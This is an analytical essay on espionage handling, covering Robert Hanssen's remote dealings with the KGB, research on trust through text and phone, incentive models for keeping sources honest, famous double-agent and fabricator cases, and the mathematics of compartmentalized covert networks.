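Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked mainly on Soviet counterintelligence, spied for Moscow in three periods between 1979 and 2001. He never told his handlers his name or agreed to meet them. Pluta's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants* (2001) quotes much of his correspondence with them.

Hanssen sold secrets to the GRU until 1981. On 4 October 1985 a letter from him reached the home of a KGB officer posted to Washington, with an inner envelope for Cherkashin. Hanssen asked for $100,000, promised original documents and named three KGB officers who had secretly worked for the United States. The documents arrived about 11 days later. On 2 November, just over four weeks after his letter, the KGB left $50,000 for him under a footbridge in a Virginia park, whereas the CIA had taken 14 months to telephone Tolkachev.

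The KGB could judge Hanssen's offer without meeting him. Ames had named the same three officers in June, so Hanssen's information matched what the KGB already knew. The Soviet authorities later executed two of the three and imprisoned the other. The FBI would hardly have sacrificed its own sources to make a dangle, or fake volunteer, look convincing.

Hanssen judged the KGB by its reputation, which his job allowed him to study. He told Cherkashin that he would not have written if he had not seen reports that the KGB held Cherkashin in esteem. But he did not intend to trust his handlers with everything. In July 1988 he wrote, "I am much safer if you know little about me."

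The KGB kept trying to arrange a meeting with Hanssen. In 1986 it sent him a plan for emergency contact in Vienna. He replied the next year, "I will not meet abroad or here." The KGB raised the subject again in 1988 and 1989, and its Russian successor, the SVR, did so in July 2000. Hanssen answered that a foreign trip would mean too many questions from his family and the government. Meeting in the United States would be easier, but it would reveal his identity, and he feared that somebody inside the Russian service might betray him.

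The two sides still became friendly on paper. The KGB congratulated him on a promotion, praised his sense of humor and once began a letter with a few lines of verse. He teased the SVR about the money it was supposedly keeping for him in Moscow, which he did not believe was in an account. When it failed to answer him in 2000, he wrote that he hated silence and that it had been "a long and lonely time". Some of this warmth was surely calculated, since one side wanted secrets and the other money, but he seems to have cared what his handlers thought of him.

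Working entirely at a distance caused problems for Hanssen and his handlers. In 1986 the KGB left a package under the wrong corner of the footbridge, and the mistake took four weeks to fix. In 1988 it could not read his computer disks until he explained how he had hidden the data on them. In 2000 he complained that he had known about the discovery of microphones at the State Department but had no quick way to warn Moscow. Even so, he gave the KGB and SVR more than 6,000 pages of documents and received more than $600,000 in cash and diamonds.

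Hanssen's one attempt to deal with a Russian officer in person failed. In July 1993, after a break of a year and a half, he approached a GRU officer in the garage of the man's apartment building. According to *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, Hanssen said he was an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB as "Ramon Garcia" and offered a package about double agents. The officer refused it, and Russia protested to the US government, apparently thinking the approach was an official provocation. The KGB had accepted Hanssen after reading his letters and documents, but seeing him in person did not help the GRU recognize him as a genuine source.

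Hanssen's case therefore disproves both claims as absolute rules, but he was an unusual source. He volunteered to spy, for reasons that included money, low self-esteem and a lifelong fascination with espionage, so we can't tell from his letters whether the KGB could have persuaded a reluctant person by mail. His counterintelligence work also helped him set terms that suited him. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General nonetheless rejects the idea that he was a "master spy", and says he escaped detection for so long mainly because the FBI's security was poor.

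### Volunteers, small jobs and false flags

Volunteers are the clearest exception to the first claim, since they accept the risk before an officer tries to win their trust. The officer still has to decide whether to believe them. Roman Ushakov, a junior officer in Russia's Interior Ministry, offered his services through the CIA's website in 2009. Yevgeny Chistov, a former Russian police officer, is thought to have volunteered online around 2011 and received an answer within ten days. Both reportedly met CIA officers abroad, so the website replaced only the initial approach at an embassy. Some professionals distrust the website altogether. The former CIA officer Colin Thompson told Cunliffe's source that the agency should treat a Russian who used it as a likely provocation or a fool.

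The Tolkachev case shows that even a cautious service can make up its mind about a source before meeting him. His letters about Soviet radar had convinced senior CIA managers by the time he first met John Guilsher in person. The meeting may have strengthened their confidence, but that confidence came mostly from the technical information he had already provided.

The first claim also doesn't apply to small jobs, but for a different reason. Somebody who thinks they are being paid to take a few photographs sees no grave risk and has little reason to ask who is paying. This doesn't fully explain disposable agents, some of whom agree to arson or murder for a stranger on Telegram. Some are reckless or desperate, and others misjudge their chances of getting caught. At Leyton, however, only Earl had to rely on the strangers, because the others joined through people they knew. A remote recruiter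 can thus use recruits' existing friendships to bring in others.

Recruiters who use a false flag may still need personal contact. The Stasi's Romeos spent months or years with the women they deceived. But the callers who posed as the FSB or the police persuaded Russians to burn enlistment offices without meeting them. For those Russians, as for Hanssen, familiarity with an institution seems to have partly replaced familiarity with a person. A principal that nobody had heard of would find it harder to rely on this.

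### Does trust form more slowly through a screen?

Researchers can't ethically test whether people would commit treason if asked by text message, so they have used games played for small sums to study trust. In *Effects of Four Computer-Mediated Communications Channels on Trust Development*, Bos, Olson and colleagues (2002) put 198 people, mostly students, into 66 groups of three strangers. Each player received 30 tokens a round, worth one cent each. Players could keep tokens, which doubled their value, or put them into a common pot, which tripled their value but was divided equally among the three players.

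A player therefore got back only one token for each one put in, but earned two for each one kept. Each player made 60 if everyone kept their tokens and 90 if everyone contributed them. But if one player kept everything while the other two contributed, that player made 120 and the others made 60 each. Every five rounds, the highest earner also received a bonus of 90 tokens, which made cheating even more tempting. The groups played 30 rounds and stopped to talk after every five, either face to face or by video, telephone or text chat.

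The text groups earned significantly less than the face-to-face, video and telephone groups, whose total earnings did not differ significantly. Face-to-face groups cooperated well from the start, while the video and telephone groups took longer to do so, which Bos and colleagues call delayed trust. Cooperation in the video and telephone groups was also more fragile. It dropped more between discussions, as players broke agreements and others retaliated. Cheap conference telephones did about as well as an elaborate video system that let players make eye contact. If this holds more widely, hearing a person matters more than seeing them.

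Fragile trust would be a serious problem in espionage, because a source may spend weeks alone with the option of confessing. But the players were risking a few dollars and were not allowed any purely social chat. A handler who writes for years has many more chances to repair trust. Other experimenters have found less difference between media. In *Communication, Expectations, and Trust*, players sent money to a partner and relied on that person to return a fair share. The results were broadly similar whether the groups had talked face to face, on Facebook or in an anonymous chat.

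Time may explain part of the disagreement. Walther and Burgoon (1992) had 96 people complete three tasks over several weeks in groups of three, some meeting in person and others leaving each other messages by computer. Relations in the computer groups grew warmer until they were close to those in the groups that met. In *Group and Interpersonal Effects in International Computer-Mediated Collaboration*, Walther (1997) described a later experiment across two countries that compared short-term with long-term partnerships, and people who thought of themselves as a group with people who thought of themselves as individuals. Some online arrangements produced better results than others, so the medium alone did not decide how well people got on.

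Joseph Walther has also argued that text can sometimes create a closer relationship than meeting in person does. AURA Lab's *Hyperpersonal Model* explains his theory. Writers have time to compose their messages and can choose which side of themselves to show, and readers fill in what they can't see with flattering guesses. Walther and Whitty (2020), in *Language, Psychology, and New New Media*, add that the two people then reinforce each other's behavior. For example, a reader who imagines that the writer is kind replies warmly, and the writer becomes kinder in response.

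Hanssen's letters fit this description quite well, though they can't prove the theory. He knew almost nothing about the people who signed themselves "your friends", so he could imagine them as the colleagues he wanted. But the same process also seems to strengthen the second claim. An officer who fills the gaps in a source's messages with flattering guesses judges that source badly. The features of text that might help a source trust an officer could therefore also make the officer easier to fool.

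Wording may offer clues to how a relationship is going. For *Linguistic Mimicry and Trust in Text-Based CMC*, Scissors, Gill and Gergle (2008) studied 26 pairs who played an investment game and discussed it by instant messenger. Within a conversation, pairs with high trust repeated more of each other's words than pairs with low trust. It is unclear whether the repetition helped create the trust or resulted from it, and a dishonest person could easily copy someone's words on purpose.

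### Rapport between police handlers and informants

Studies of police informants provide evidence from real relationships, although informants usually face less danger than a spy in Moscow. For *Eliciting human intelligence* (2020), Nunan, Stanier and colleagues interviewed 24 police handlers in England and Wales, who considered rapport essential. But officers' accounts of their own methods can be unreliable. In an earlier study by another researcher, officers said rapport was important, but recordings of their interviews did not contain the behavior they had described.

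Nunan, Stanier and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of rapport on intelligence yield*, avoided this problem by listening to 105 recorded telephone calls between handlers and informants. The calls came from one English police force in 2018 and lasted about seven minutes on average. The handlers did not know at the time that researchers would study them. The researchers measured how much intelligence each call produced and counted three kinds of behavior: attention (such as summarizing what the informant had said), positivity (such as friendliness and empathy), and coordination (such as agreeing on the purpose of the call).

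Calls with more rapport tended to yield more intelligence. Attention and coordination were each linked to more intelligence too, but positivity was not. A handler who listens well may therefore get more from an informant than one who is charming, and listening works well by telephone. The study can't show which caused which, though, because an informant with a lot to report also gives the handler more to summarize and ask about.

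The sample included only seven handlers and seven informants, who already had working relationships. Handlers and informants in England also meet in person. The calls show that they can keep a relationship productive by telephone, but give little evidence about whether they could have started one that way.

### Will deepfakes make meetings more valuable?

Most of this research assumes that people know they are dealing with a real person. Mulligan argues that AI is weakening that assumption. Criminals can already use deepfakes, AI imitations of a person's voice or appearance, to sound like a relative and persuade people to send money. Mulligan therefore thinks it is rational to trust all electronic messages less, including those that seem to come from a source. A dead drop avoids electronics and gives the officer some confidence that the right person left the information.

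His other argument concerns persuasion. He imagines that Diane is trying to work out whether an attack will happen tomorrow, and somebody tells her something relevant. How convincing she finds the message depends partly on whether an attack is really coming and partly on skillful persuasion, but she can't separate the two. The more the persuasion contributes, the less she should change her mind.

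Suppose Diane thinks an attack is 30% likely, and someone tells her it will happen. This person convinces people 90% of the time when telling the truth and 30% of the time when lying. If Diane is convinced, she should raise her estimate to about 56%. If the person is equally convincing when lying, she should stay at 30%. Mulligan concludes that as AI gets better at tailoring messages to individuals, people may have good reason to put less trust in anything they don't hear in person.

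The argument about persuasion doesn't quite support this conclusion, because it applies to conversations in person as well as to electronic messages. Mulligan himself describes officers receiving live advice from an AI through an earpiece or smart glasses. Diane would then have to distrust a charming visitor as much as a charming email. The Stasi's Romeo agents were also persuasive in person without AI.

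The argument about deepfakes is stronger, but people who already know each other can check who is writing in other ways. Hanssen's handlers mentioned old details that an impostor would be unlikely to know, such as a code they had once used for dates. He thanked them and called it highly professional. This check would not have protected him if somebody had stolen the old letters or forced a handler to cooperate, and it can't help people with no shared history. A meeting would help most at first contact, but Mulligan suggests using AI even there, to screen walk-ins before a case officer is exposed to them.

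AI may also make physical contact more dangerous. The journalist David Ignatius, quoted in a 2026 Cipher Brief article, predicts that "human spies in the field will become rare". One reason is that cameras can record an officer walking to a dead drop and a source visiting the same place a week later, and software can connect the two. Mulligan agrees that surveillance will get much harder to avoid, but says in Defense One's *AI may revive old-school tradecraft even as it transforms intelligence work* (2026) that espionage will need "a real, essential human element" for the foreseeable future. Both could be partly right, because if meetings become more useful and more dangerous, services will probably hold fewer and save them for sources worth the risk, much as Gioe expects.

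Physical contact can't prove that a source's information is true. An officer who collects a package from a dead drop may be confident about who left it, but Mulligan acknowledges that the source could be lying or mistaken.

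## How does a handler keep a source honest and productive?

A handler who knows that a report came from the right person still has to decide whether to believe it. The source worked out of sight and knows far better than the handler whether the report is based on a document or a guess. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, where an "agent" is anyone hired to act for someone else. A company has the same problem with a traveling salesman, but a handler and a source can't sue each other as a company and a salesman can.

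Spies usually can't sue for pay they were promised. In 1861 Abraham Lincoln hired William Lloyd to spy in the South for $200 a month, but Lloyd received only his expenses. After he died, his estate sued for the salary. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the Supreme Court threw the case out because a trial would reveal what both sides had agreed to keep secret.

Elyesa Bazna, the British ambassador's valet in Ankara, had a similar experience when he sold secret British documents to Germany during the Second World War under the code name Cicero. *Ethics of Human Intelligence Operations* (Petkus, 2010) describes how Bazna's case officer, L. C. Moyzisch, deliberately counted the money slowly in front of him and felt that it gave him some power over Bazna. But the Germans paid Bazna in forged British banknotes, and after the war the German government refused to compensate him. The Germans also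 got little from the deal, because they doubted that Bazna was genuine and never used what he gave them.

### When does honest work pay better than faking it?

Suppose a handler offers an operative a payment *w* for a task. The task costs the operative *c* in time and expenses and carries a probability *p* of a loss *L* from arrest and its consequences. The operative can instead stay at home and send in a faked result. The handler detects a fake with probability *d* and then doesn't pay.

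On average, honest work leaves the operative with *w* − *c* − *pL*, and faking leaves (1 − *d*)*w*. Honest work is at least as good when

*d* × *w* ≥ *c* + *p* × *L*.

If the task costs the source €100 and carries a 5% chance of losing €20,000, the source's expected cost is €1,100. A handler who catches half of all fakes must pay at least €2,200, while one who catches 90% can pay about €1,222. Even a handler who catches every fake has to pay €1,100 to make the job worth taking, and the extra pay is needed only because the handler can't watch the source work.

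The amount a handler has to offer also depends on how far the operative trusts the handler's promise. If the operative expects the handler to break it half the time, an honest result and an undetected fake are each worth half as much to the operative. The handler who catches 90% of fakes then has to offer about €2,444.

A handler can pay less to keep a source honest when the relationship is longer. Suppose an operative caught faking also loses future work worth €1,000. The handler who catches only half of all fakes can then keep the operative honest by paying €1,200 instead of €2,200. This helps explain why services like to keep part of a source's money in escrow, and why a handler who plans to use someone once has so little control.

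The model doesn't account for the many people who dislike risk and would want to be paid more than the average loss, or for the some who would do the work for nothing because they believe in it. It also assumes that people fake results only to avoid effort and danger. An operative who secretly works for the other side has a different reason, and higher pay won't remove it.

### What does a few hundred euros suggest?

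Many of the people who traveled across Europe to commit sabotage for Russia received only a few hundred euros. Suppose a recruit accepts €400 to set a fire, which is hard to fake, and spends €100 doing it. That leaves €300 to cover the risk of arrest. If arrest would cost the recruit €20,000, they must think the chance of it is no more than 1.5%.

But €20,000 is a very low value to put on each year of a long prison sentence. Ugnius Asmena received seven years for his part in the Leyton fire. At €20,000 a year, that would be a loss of €140,000, and €300 would compensate for only about a 0.2% chance of it, or one in 500. A recruit would have to be very optimistic to think the chance of arrest was that low.

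Recruits often expected much more than they received, which partly explains why they took the risk. The teenager who set fire to the IKEA store in Vilnius had been promised €10,000. Under the same cost assumptions, that sum would offset a 7% chance of losing €140,000, which is a less absurd gamble. His worst mistake may have been trusting the recruiter. Others did not understand that the job was sabotage, or needed the money too badly to think about prison.

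Recruiters also hear mainly from people who see little danger. If a recruiter offers €400 to several hundred strangers, those who understand the risk will ignore the message. Those who reply will work for little money but are likely to be careless.

### The handler's tools

Some of the best published advice on managing operatives comes from MI5, the British security service, which persuaded captured German spies to work for it as double agents. A double agent is an operative whom one service believes it is running but who serves another. The Oxford historian J. C. Masterman chaired the Twenty Committee, which decided what these agents could tell Germany. *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972) is the secret report he wrote at the end of the war.

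Masterman recommends agreeing on generous, fixed pay as early as possible. MI5 also gave willing double agents a percentage of the money Germany sent them, which encouraged them to suggest ways of getting more. Paying in stages or through escrow gives a source something to lose, but only if the source believes the money exists. Robert Hanssen, for example, did not believe Moscow when it said it was keeping an account for him.

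Paying for each report creates a different problem, because it gives sources a reason to fabricate. Mulligan lists several motives for fabrication, including loss of access, fear of being dropped and the wish for more money. These can easily occur together. A source who has moved to a new job with little access to useful information can admit it and lose the income, or start inventing reports. A fixed salary makes it easier for a source to admit having little to report that month, but it also gives them less reason to gather more.

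A handler can expose a fabricator by asking for something the service already knows, or for details too trivial for a liar to have prepared. British interrogators used the second method on German spies who claimed to have escaped through France and Spain. In Masterman's example, an interrogator asks a man about the ferry across a little river, and the man describes the ferry, although the real route crossed a bridge.

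Such questions work less well against a double agent, because the opposing service can prepare the answers and supply true information. MI5 spent months or years building its double agents' reputations in this way. If Germany wanted a report on factories in Wolverhampton, MI5 tried to send the double agent there to look at them as a real spy would.

Cross-checking is stronger, but it requires independent sources. The Twenty Committee compared the reports of different double agents to keep them from contradicting each other or sounding too similar. For most of the war, MI5 controlled essentially all of Germany's spies in Britain. A German officer who compared two spies' reports was therefore comparing two British stories, and their agreement made both more convincing.

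The CIA also uses the polygraph, which records physical reactions such as breathing and pulse while a person answers questions. *CIA and the Polygraph* (Sullivan, 2017) credits the agency's examiners with uncovering a large double-agent operation during the Korean War. But *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003), a review for the US government, calls the evidence for polygraph testing "scanty and scientifically weak". In one of the review's examples, reported by CBS News, a test strict enough to catch eight of ten spies among 10,000 employees would also flag about 1,600 innocent people.

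A failed test is more likely to be correct for foreign sources, because far more of them may be false. Suppose a service gives the same test to 100 sources, half of them double agents. About 40 double agents and eight honest sources would fail. The other ten double agents would pass and make up almost a fifth of the sources the service then trusted. More could pass if they were trained to beat the test. Scott Carmichael, a retired American counterintelligence officer, has written that one Cuban double agent after another beat the CIA's polygraph. Mulligan mentions an AI system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, but he expects it to do less well in the field.

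Emotional support helps a source endure the work and gives the handler a chance to notice trouble. Engelsberg Ideas describes a CIA officer who prayed with a source from a country that did not allow religion. Masterman thought double agents were prone to vanity and brooding, so MI5 tried to find them ordinary jobs. James Lawler, a former CIA recruiter, recalls that many of his sources regarded him as their therapist and came to meetings wondering how to please him. He saw this as a strength because they went to great lengths to steal secrets, but a source who wants to please may also exaggerate or leave out bad news.

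A promise of rescue makes the work less frightening. If a source believes an escape plan would halve the €20,000 loss in the earlier example, a handler who catches half of all fakes can pay €1,200 instead of €2,200. But the source can't test the plan before needing it, and may not want to use it. Tolkachev refused to leave Moscow because of his family.

A handler rarely needs to state a threat, since the source has already committed a serious crime and the handler can prove it. The threat is weaker than it looks, because exposing a source also ends the operation and may expose the handler. MI5 could more credibly threaten its captured spies with prison or execution. Masterman still found that a willing double agent was worth far more than one "working under compulsion". He warned that a man who had changed sides to save his life might later feel so ashamed that he would rather die than continue.

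MI5 could also watch its double agents more closely than most handlers can watch their sources, which largely solved the problem of work the handler can't see. But this took a lot of staff. Masterman estimates that a single captured parachutist might need half a dozen people: a case officer, a radio operator, at least two guards, a housekeeper and perhaps an officer with a car.

### Juan Pujol's imaginary network

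Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who hated Nazism, offered to spy for Britain in 1941 and was turned down. He then persuaded German intelligence in Madrid that he was a fanatical Nazi who could spy in London. He went to Lisbon instead and invented his reports using a guidebook and the public library. MI5's *Agent GARBO* says he told the Germans that men in Glasgow "would do anything for a litre of wine". The claim would have puzzled anyone who knew Glasgow, but his handlers did not notice anything wrong with it.

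Thames & Hudson's *GARBO* (2026), an extract from a book on MI5's archive, explains that British codebreakers read messages between Madrid and Berlin about a spy in Britain who was making many false claims. The British noticed the falsehoods before the Germans did because they could check his reports against Britain itself. MI5 brought the spy, Pujol, to London in April 1942, gave him the code name Garbo and paired him with a Spanish-speaking case officer, Tomás Harris.

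The two men invented 27 sub-agents, including a Venezuelan in Glasgow and a Welsh fascist in Swansea. They wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words, and Pujol's network and Madrid exchanged more than 500 radio messages between January 1944 and D-Day. Some of the best reports were true but useless to the Germans. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, Pujol wrote that a convoy had left the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. MI5 made sure the letter was postmarked before the landings but arrived too late. The Germans apologized for the delay and called his reports magnificent.

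On 9 June 1944, three days after D-Day, Pujol told Germany that the Normandy landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. The Germans kept 21 divisions waiting there through July and August. Pujol was only partly responsible, because other double agents supported the story and Hitler already thought Calais the most likely target. The Germans did not blame him when no second landing came, and they awarded him the Iron Cross at the end of July.

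Pujol began as a fabricator and became a double agent. *Observations on Double Agent*, an article in the CIA's journal, separates the two because a fabricator works for himself rather than for a rival service. The distinction matters to a suspicious handler because a fabricator knows only what he can invent or look up, while a double agent has a government's help.

The German officers also had personal reasons not to examine their spies too closely. In the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, any officer could recruit and run a spy, and Masterman writes that many officers owed their prestige, and presumably their income, to how well their spies were regarded. When Berlin doubted a spy, his handler became his main defender. MI5 once deliberately made crass mistakes in running a double agent so that the Germans would realize he was under British control, but they kept trusting him.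 Between 1940 and 1945, Germany sent about £85,000 to the spies MI5 controlled, which nearly covered the cost of the deception.

The handler is thus part of the principal-agent problem. Headquarters relies on him to judge the source, but he may lose his reputation if the judgment is unfavorable. Masterman saw a milder version of this problem at MI5, where case officers became obsessed with their own cases, and he thought someone else should set the policy for each case.

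### The CIA's false sources in Cuba

In 1987 the Cuban intelligence officer Florentino Aspillaga defected and told the CIA that dozens of its Cuban sources were really working for Havana. *Castro's Secrets* (Coffey 2012), a review of a book by the former CIA analyst Brian Latell, puts the number at more than four dozen. Cuba had discovered some of the CIA's sources and turned them, and it had also sent dangles, people planted for the CIA to recruit. One defector recalled that when Cuban intelligence learned that a CIA officer was interested in someone abroad, it tried to reach that person first.

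Cuba then made the story public. The Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim* describes a press conference at which ten self-declared double agents displayed CIA radios hidden in a picnic basket and toolboxes, and hollow rocks where they said the agency had left them money. One said the CIA had given him a medal. Cuba staged the event as propaganda, and the ten also accused the CIA, with almost no evidence, of spreading dengue fever. But the defector's account supports their central claim.

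The CIA could not control these people by withholding money, because their loyalty was to Havana. According to one defector, 95% of Cuba's operatives were unpaid. Higher pay would only have given the Cuban government more American money. Better checking might have helped, but the CIA would have needed information from someone in Cuba whom Havana did not control.

Double agents fooled the CIA in East Germany and Russia as well as Cuba. The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* summarizes an article by Benjamin Fischer, formerly the agency's chief historian, who counted nearly 100 false recruits across the three countries. The CIA paid one Russian dangle, Aleksandr Zhomov, an estimated $1 million. In 1995 the agency admitted that since 1986 it had based 35 highly classified reports on information from double agents, and another 60 on sources it suspected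 Moscow of controlling.

Fischer had sued the CIA over his treatment there, so he was not a neutral critic. The agency argued in its defense that even controlled sources had supplied some good intelligence. This is probably true, since a double agent has to supply some to be believed. But two former senior officials, Robert Gates and Bobby Ray Inman, confirmed much of the failure. Fischer also accuses the CIA's Soviet division of continuing to run sources it knew were false to hide the loss of its real ones. If he is right, its officers had much the same incentive as the Abwehr's.

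### Curveball and the bombing at Khost

Rafid al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999, told German intelligence that Iraq had built mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The Germans gave him the code name Curveball and passed his claims to the United States, where the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports based on them. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell used al-Janabi's account at the United Nations to argue that Iraq was hiding weapons. The mobile laboratories did not exist, and in 2011 al-Janabi admitted that he had made them up.

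The United States had almost no chance to test him because the Germans refused to let American intelligence officers question him, and the one American who met him before the war was a doctor. Almost 100 reports came from this one man, though they could look like a large body of evidence. Another Iraqi seemed to confirm part of the story, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labeled that second man a fabricator, and the warning did not reach everyone who used his information. As with Pujol, the audience was ready to believe the story.

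Humam al-Balawi, a Jordanian doctor who wrote for jihadist websites, deceived his handlers with deadlier results. Jordanian intelligence arrested him in January 2009, recruited him and sent him to Pakistan to infiltrate al-Qaeda. He sent back evidence that he had got close to senior figures, and the CIA hoped he would lead it to Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command. On 30 December he came to a CIA base near Khost in Afghanistan. Nobody searched him before he reached the waiting officers, and he set off a suicide vest, killing seven CIA officers and contractors, a Jordanian intelligence officer and an Afghan driver.

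No CIA officer had met al-Balawi before that day, so the meeting was partly meant to find out whether he could be trusted. But the officers treated him as if they already trusted him. They wanted to show him respect, and reportedly had a birthday cake ready. Weeks earlier, a Jordanian officer had warned a CIA colleague that al-Balawi might be working for al-Qaeda, but the warning never reached the base. His reports had passed the tests because al-Qaeda was helping him produce them.

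### What does a handler owe a source?

Petkus gives both moral and practical reasons for keeping promises to sources and their families. A service that abandons people will find it harder to recruit others. In May 1963, when Oleg Penkovsky was under sentence of death in Moscow, CIA officers wrote a memo proposing that the agency show concern for him. They argued mainly that future sources would notice how it treated him, though Petkus thinks the official language may also have reflected some real sympathy.

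A handler who asks someone to risk prison should at least be honest about the danger. Headquarters can make this difficult because it wants answers to its questions, and Petkus points out that people far from the consequences of a decision may make it less carefully. A source once told a CIA officer that the officer might think of him once or twice a month, but that he would think of the officer every day. He added that the officer was responsible for the lives of his family and tribe.

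Relationships end when a source retires, loses access or is arrested, or when the service loses interest. Masterman advised against closing a case permanently, because many that seemed hopeless later revived. MI5 took good care of Pujol. When it feared in September 1944 that somebody was about to expose him, it hid him and pretended that an invented deputy had taken over his invented network. It also gave him a British honor. He moved to Venezuela and did not tell his story publicly until the 1980s.

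The evidence on abandoned sources consists of scattered cases, which are least likely to include those who quietly returned to ordinary life. Some sources try to return to spying, as Hanssen did after years without contact. Others seek recognition. Greville Wynne, a British businessman who had carried Penkovsky's material to the West, later told increasingly glamorous stories about his role. He also sued or threatened to sue several people and news organizations, without success. Britain had traded a Soviet spy for his release from prison, so it had not simply abandoned him, but Petkus suspects that his publicity-seeking worried British intelligence at times.

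Some sources ask for what they believe the service promised. A couple from the Soviet bloc said that the CIA had persuaded them to spy by promising to support them for life. The agency helped the husband find work at an American bank and stopped paying him once he earned enough. When he lost the job in 1997, it refused to resume the payments. The couple sued, and in 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them, relying on the case of Lincoln's spy. A source whose claim is refused can still go to a journalist or a rival service, and the damage will depend on how much the handler let the source learn.

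## How are networks divided so that one arrest does not expose the rest?

An abandoned or captured source can give away only what he or she knows. Intelligence services and underground groups therefore limit what each member of a network knows, a practice called compartmentalization. The basic rule is "need to know". A courier, for instance, has to know where to collect a package, but not what is in it or who will use it.

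A network can be divided into small cells. The members of a cell know each other, and ideally only one of them has contact with anybody outside. A cut-out can carry messages between two cells that never meet, so police who break up one cell have to find the cut-out before they can reach the other. With a dead drop, the person who leaves a package never has to see who collects it.

Dividing a network this way slows its work. A question that two people could settle in a minute in person may take days to pass through a cut-out and back. One misplaced package delayed Hanssen and the KGB by four weeks. Cells that don't know about each other may also do the same job twice or get in each other's way. *The Business Habits of Highly Effective Terrorists* (Shapiro, 2013) describes how Gerry Bradley of the Provisional IRA dealt with this in Belfast in 1973. He made his subordinates report every day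 on the operations they were planning, which prevented collisions but meant that one man knew about all of them.

Compartments also fail if the members already know each other. In the 1950s the CIA chose a group of lawyers in East Berlin to form an underground resistance and divided them into cells of three. According to Lindelauf's *De relevantie van sociale en complexe netwerktheorie in counter-terrorism en counter-insurgency* (2009), the agency overlooked that they all knew each other, and the whole network collapsed when the Soviets arrested one of them. Russia's online recruiters have a similar problem when their recruits bring in friends, as at Leyton.

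### How the Red Orchestra came apart

German security services gave the name Red Orchestra to the Soviet spy networks they discovered in Western Europe during the Second World War. The CIA's *The Rote Kapelle* (1979), a history based mostly on statements by captured Soviet officers, describes groups in Belgium, the Netherlands, France, Germany and Switzerland. Some of these groups were well separated at first. Konstantin Jeffremov came to Belgium in 1939 to work independently, and Leopold Trepper, who organized Soviet military intelligence networks across Western Europe, did not know what Jeffremov was doing there.

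This separation became harder to maintain after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. A group in Berlin around Harro Schulze-Boysen, an officer in the German air ministry, had been passing information through Soviet diplomats, who now had to leave. Moscow told Victor Sukolov, the head of the Belgian network, to take codes and radio instructions to Berlin. He met Schulze-Boysen that autumn, and they agreed to send the group's reports to Moscow through Brussels.

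The Germans had been intercepting Sukolov's radio messages since June. In December 1941 they raided a house in Brussels and arrested his radio operator, the woman who encoded the messages and two others. Sukolov escaped to France. In May 1942 Jeffremov took over what remained of the Belgian network. This connected his own group to one the Germans had already penetrated.

He also began working with Abraham Rajchmann, a forger who had made false papers for both Trepper and Sukolov. Rajchmann was in close contact with a man called Mathieu, who was secretly working for the Germans. Trepper repeatedly ordered Rajchmann to break off contact, but Rajchmann ignored him. In June, after the Germans arrested Trepper's radio operators in Paris, Trepper started sending messages through Johannes Wenzel, who was already transmitting for Jeffremov.

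On 22 July the Germans arrested Jeffremov at a meeting with Mathieu that Rajchmann had arranged. Jeffremov agreed to cooperate and betrayed Maurice Peper, who carried messages between him and Rajchmann. Peper in turn betrayed Anton Winterink, the leader of a Dutch group, and the Germans caught Winterink in Amsterdam on 18 August. They arrested Rajchmann two weeks later. He changed sides and, in October, urged his captured mistress, Malvina Gruber, to do the same. The Germans then used the couple to help break up Trepper's network in Paris.

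The Germans found the Berlin network through old radio traffic, much of which they deciphered that summer. One message from 1941 contained the Berlin addresses that Sukolov needed for his visit. The Gestapo arrested Schulze-Boysen at the end of August, and the Nazis executed him in December. Horst Kopkow, a Gestapo officer who had worked on the case, told interrogators after the war that his side could penetrate the German network only through the Belgian one (Kopkow, in *Supplement to notes on the Espionage Organization "Rote Kapelle"*). His account deserves some suspicion because he was a prisoner describing his own successes, but the CIA also traces the first German arrests to the deciphered messages.

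The Germans tried to hide the arrests from survivors. They had Jeffremov write to Rajchmann that all was well, and they used captured radio operators to keep sending messages to Moscow. The Jewish Virtual Library gives a total of more than 600 arrests, but it dates the first ones several months too late, so the figure is only a rough guide.

The people who did the most damage when captured were useful to several groups. Every group needed false papers and a way to reach Moscow, but there were few forgers and radio operators. Each new link between groups also solved a problem. Without Sukolov's trip, the Berlin group might have stayed hidden longer, but it would have struggled to get information to the Soviet Union just when Moscow needed it most.

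### Measuring secrecy against information

In *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009) model a network mathematically as a set of people joined by links and look for the pattern of links that best balances secrecy with the flow of information. Chuang and D'Orsogna (2019) give the full formulas in *Mathematical Models of Radicalization and Terrorism*.

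Suppose a network has *n* members and *m* links, the authorities are equally likely to catch any member, and a captured member exposes all of his or her direct contacts. Secrecy is the share of the network that remains hidden after one capture, on average:

secrecy = (*n*² − *n* − 2*m*) / *n*²

Information depends on distance, the smallest number of links a message must cross to get from one person to another. The model adds up the distances for every ordered pair, so that A to B and B to A both count:

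information = *n*(*n* − 1) / (sum of all distances)

In a star of ten people, one organizer knows the other nine, who don't know each other. Capturing the organizer exposes everyone. Capturing anyone else exposes only that person and the organizer, leaving 80% hidden, so average secrecy is 0.72. The organizer is one step from each of the others, who are two steps from each other. Counted in both directions, the distances add up to 162, and information is 90/162, or 0.56.

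In a ring, each person knows two neighbors, so one capture exposes three people. This gives a secrecy score of 0.70, but a message may have to cross five links, and the information score is only 0.36. In a fully linked group, everyone can talk directly to everyone else, but one capture exposes the whole group.

Lindelauf and colleagues judge the balance by multiplying the two scores. The table adds a fourth arrangement, in which each person has three contacts and can reach anyone else in at most two steps. The last column uses the second version of the model, in which well-connected people are more likely to be caught.

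| Ten people arranged as | Links | Secrecy | Information | Product, equal chances | Product, central members likelier to be caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 9 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
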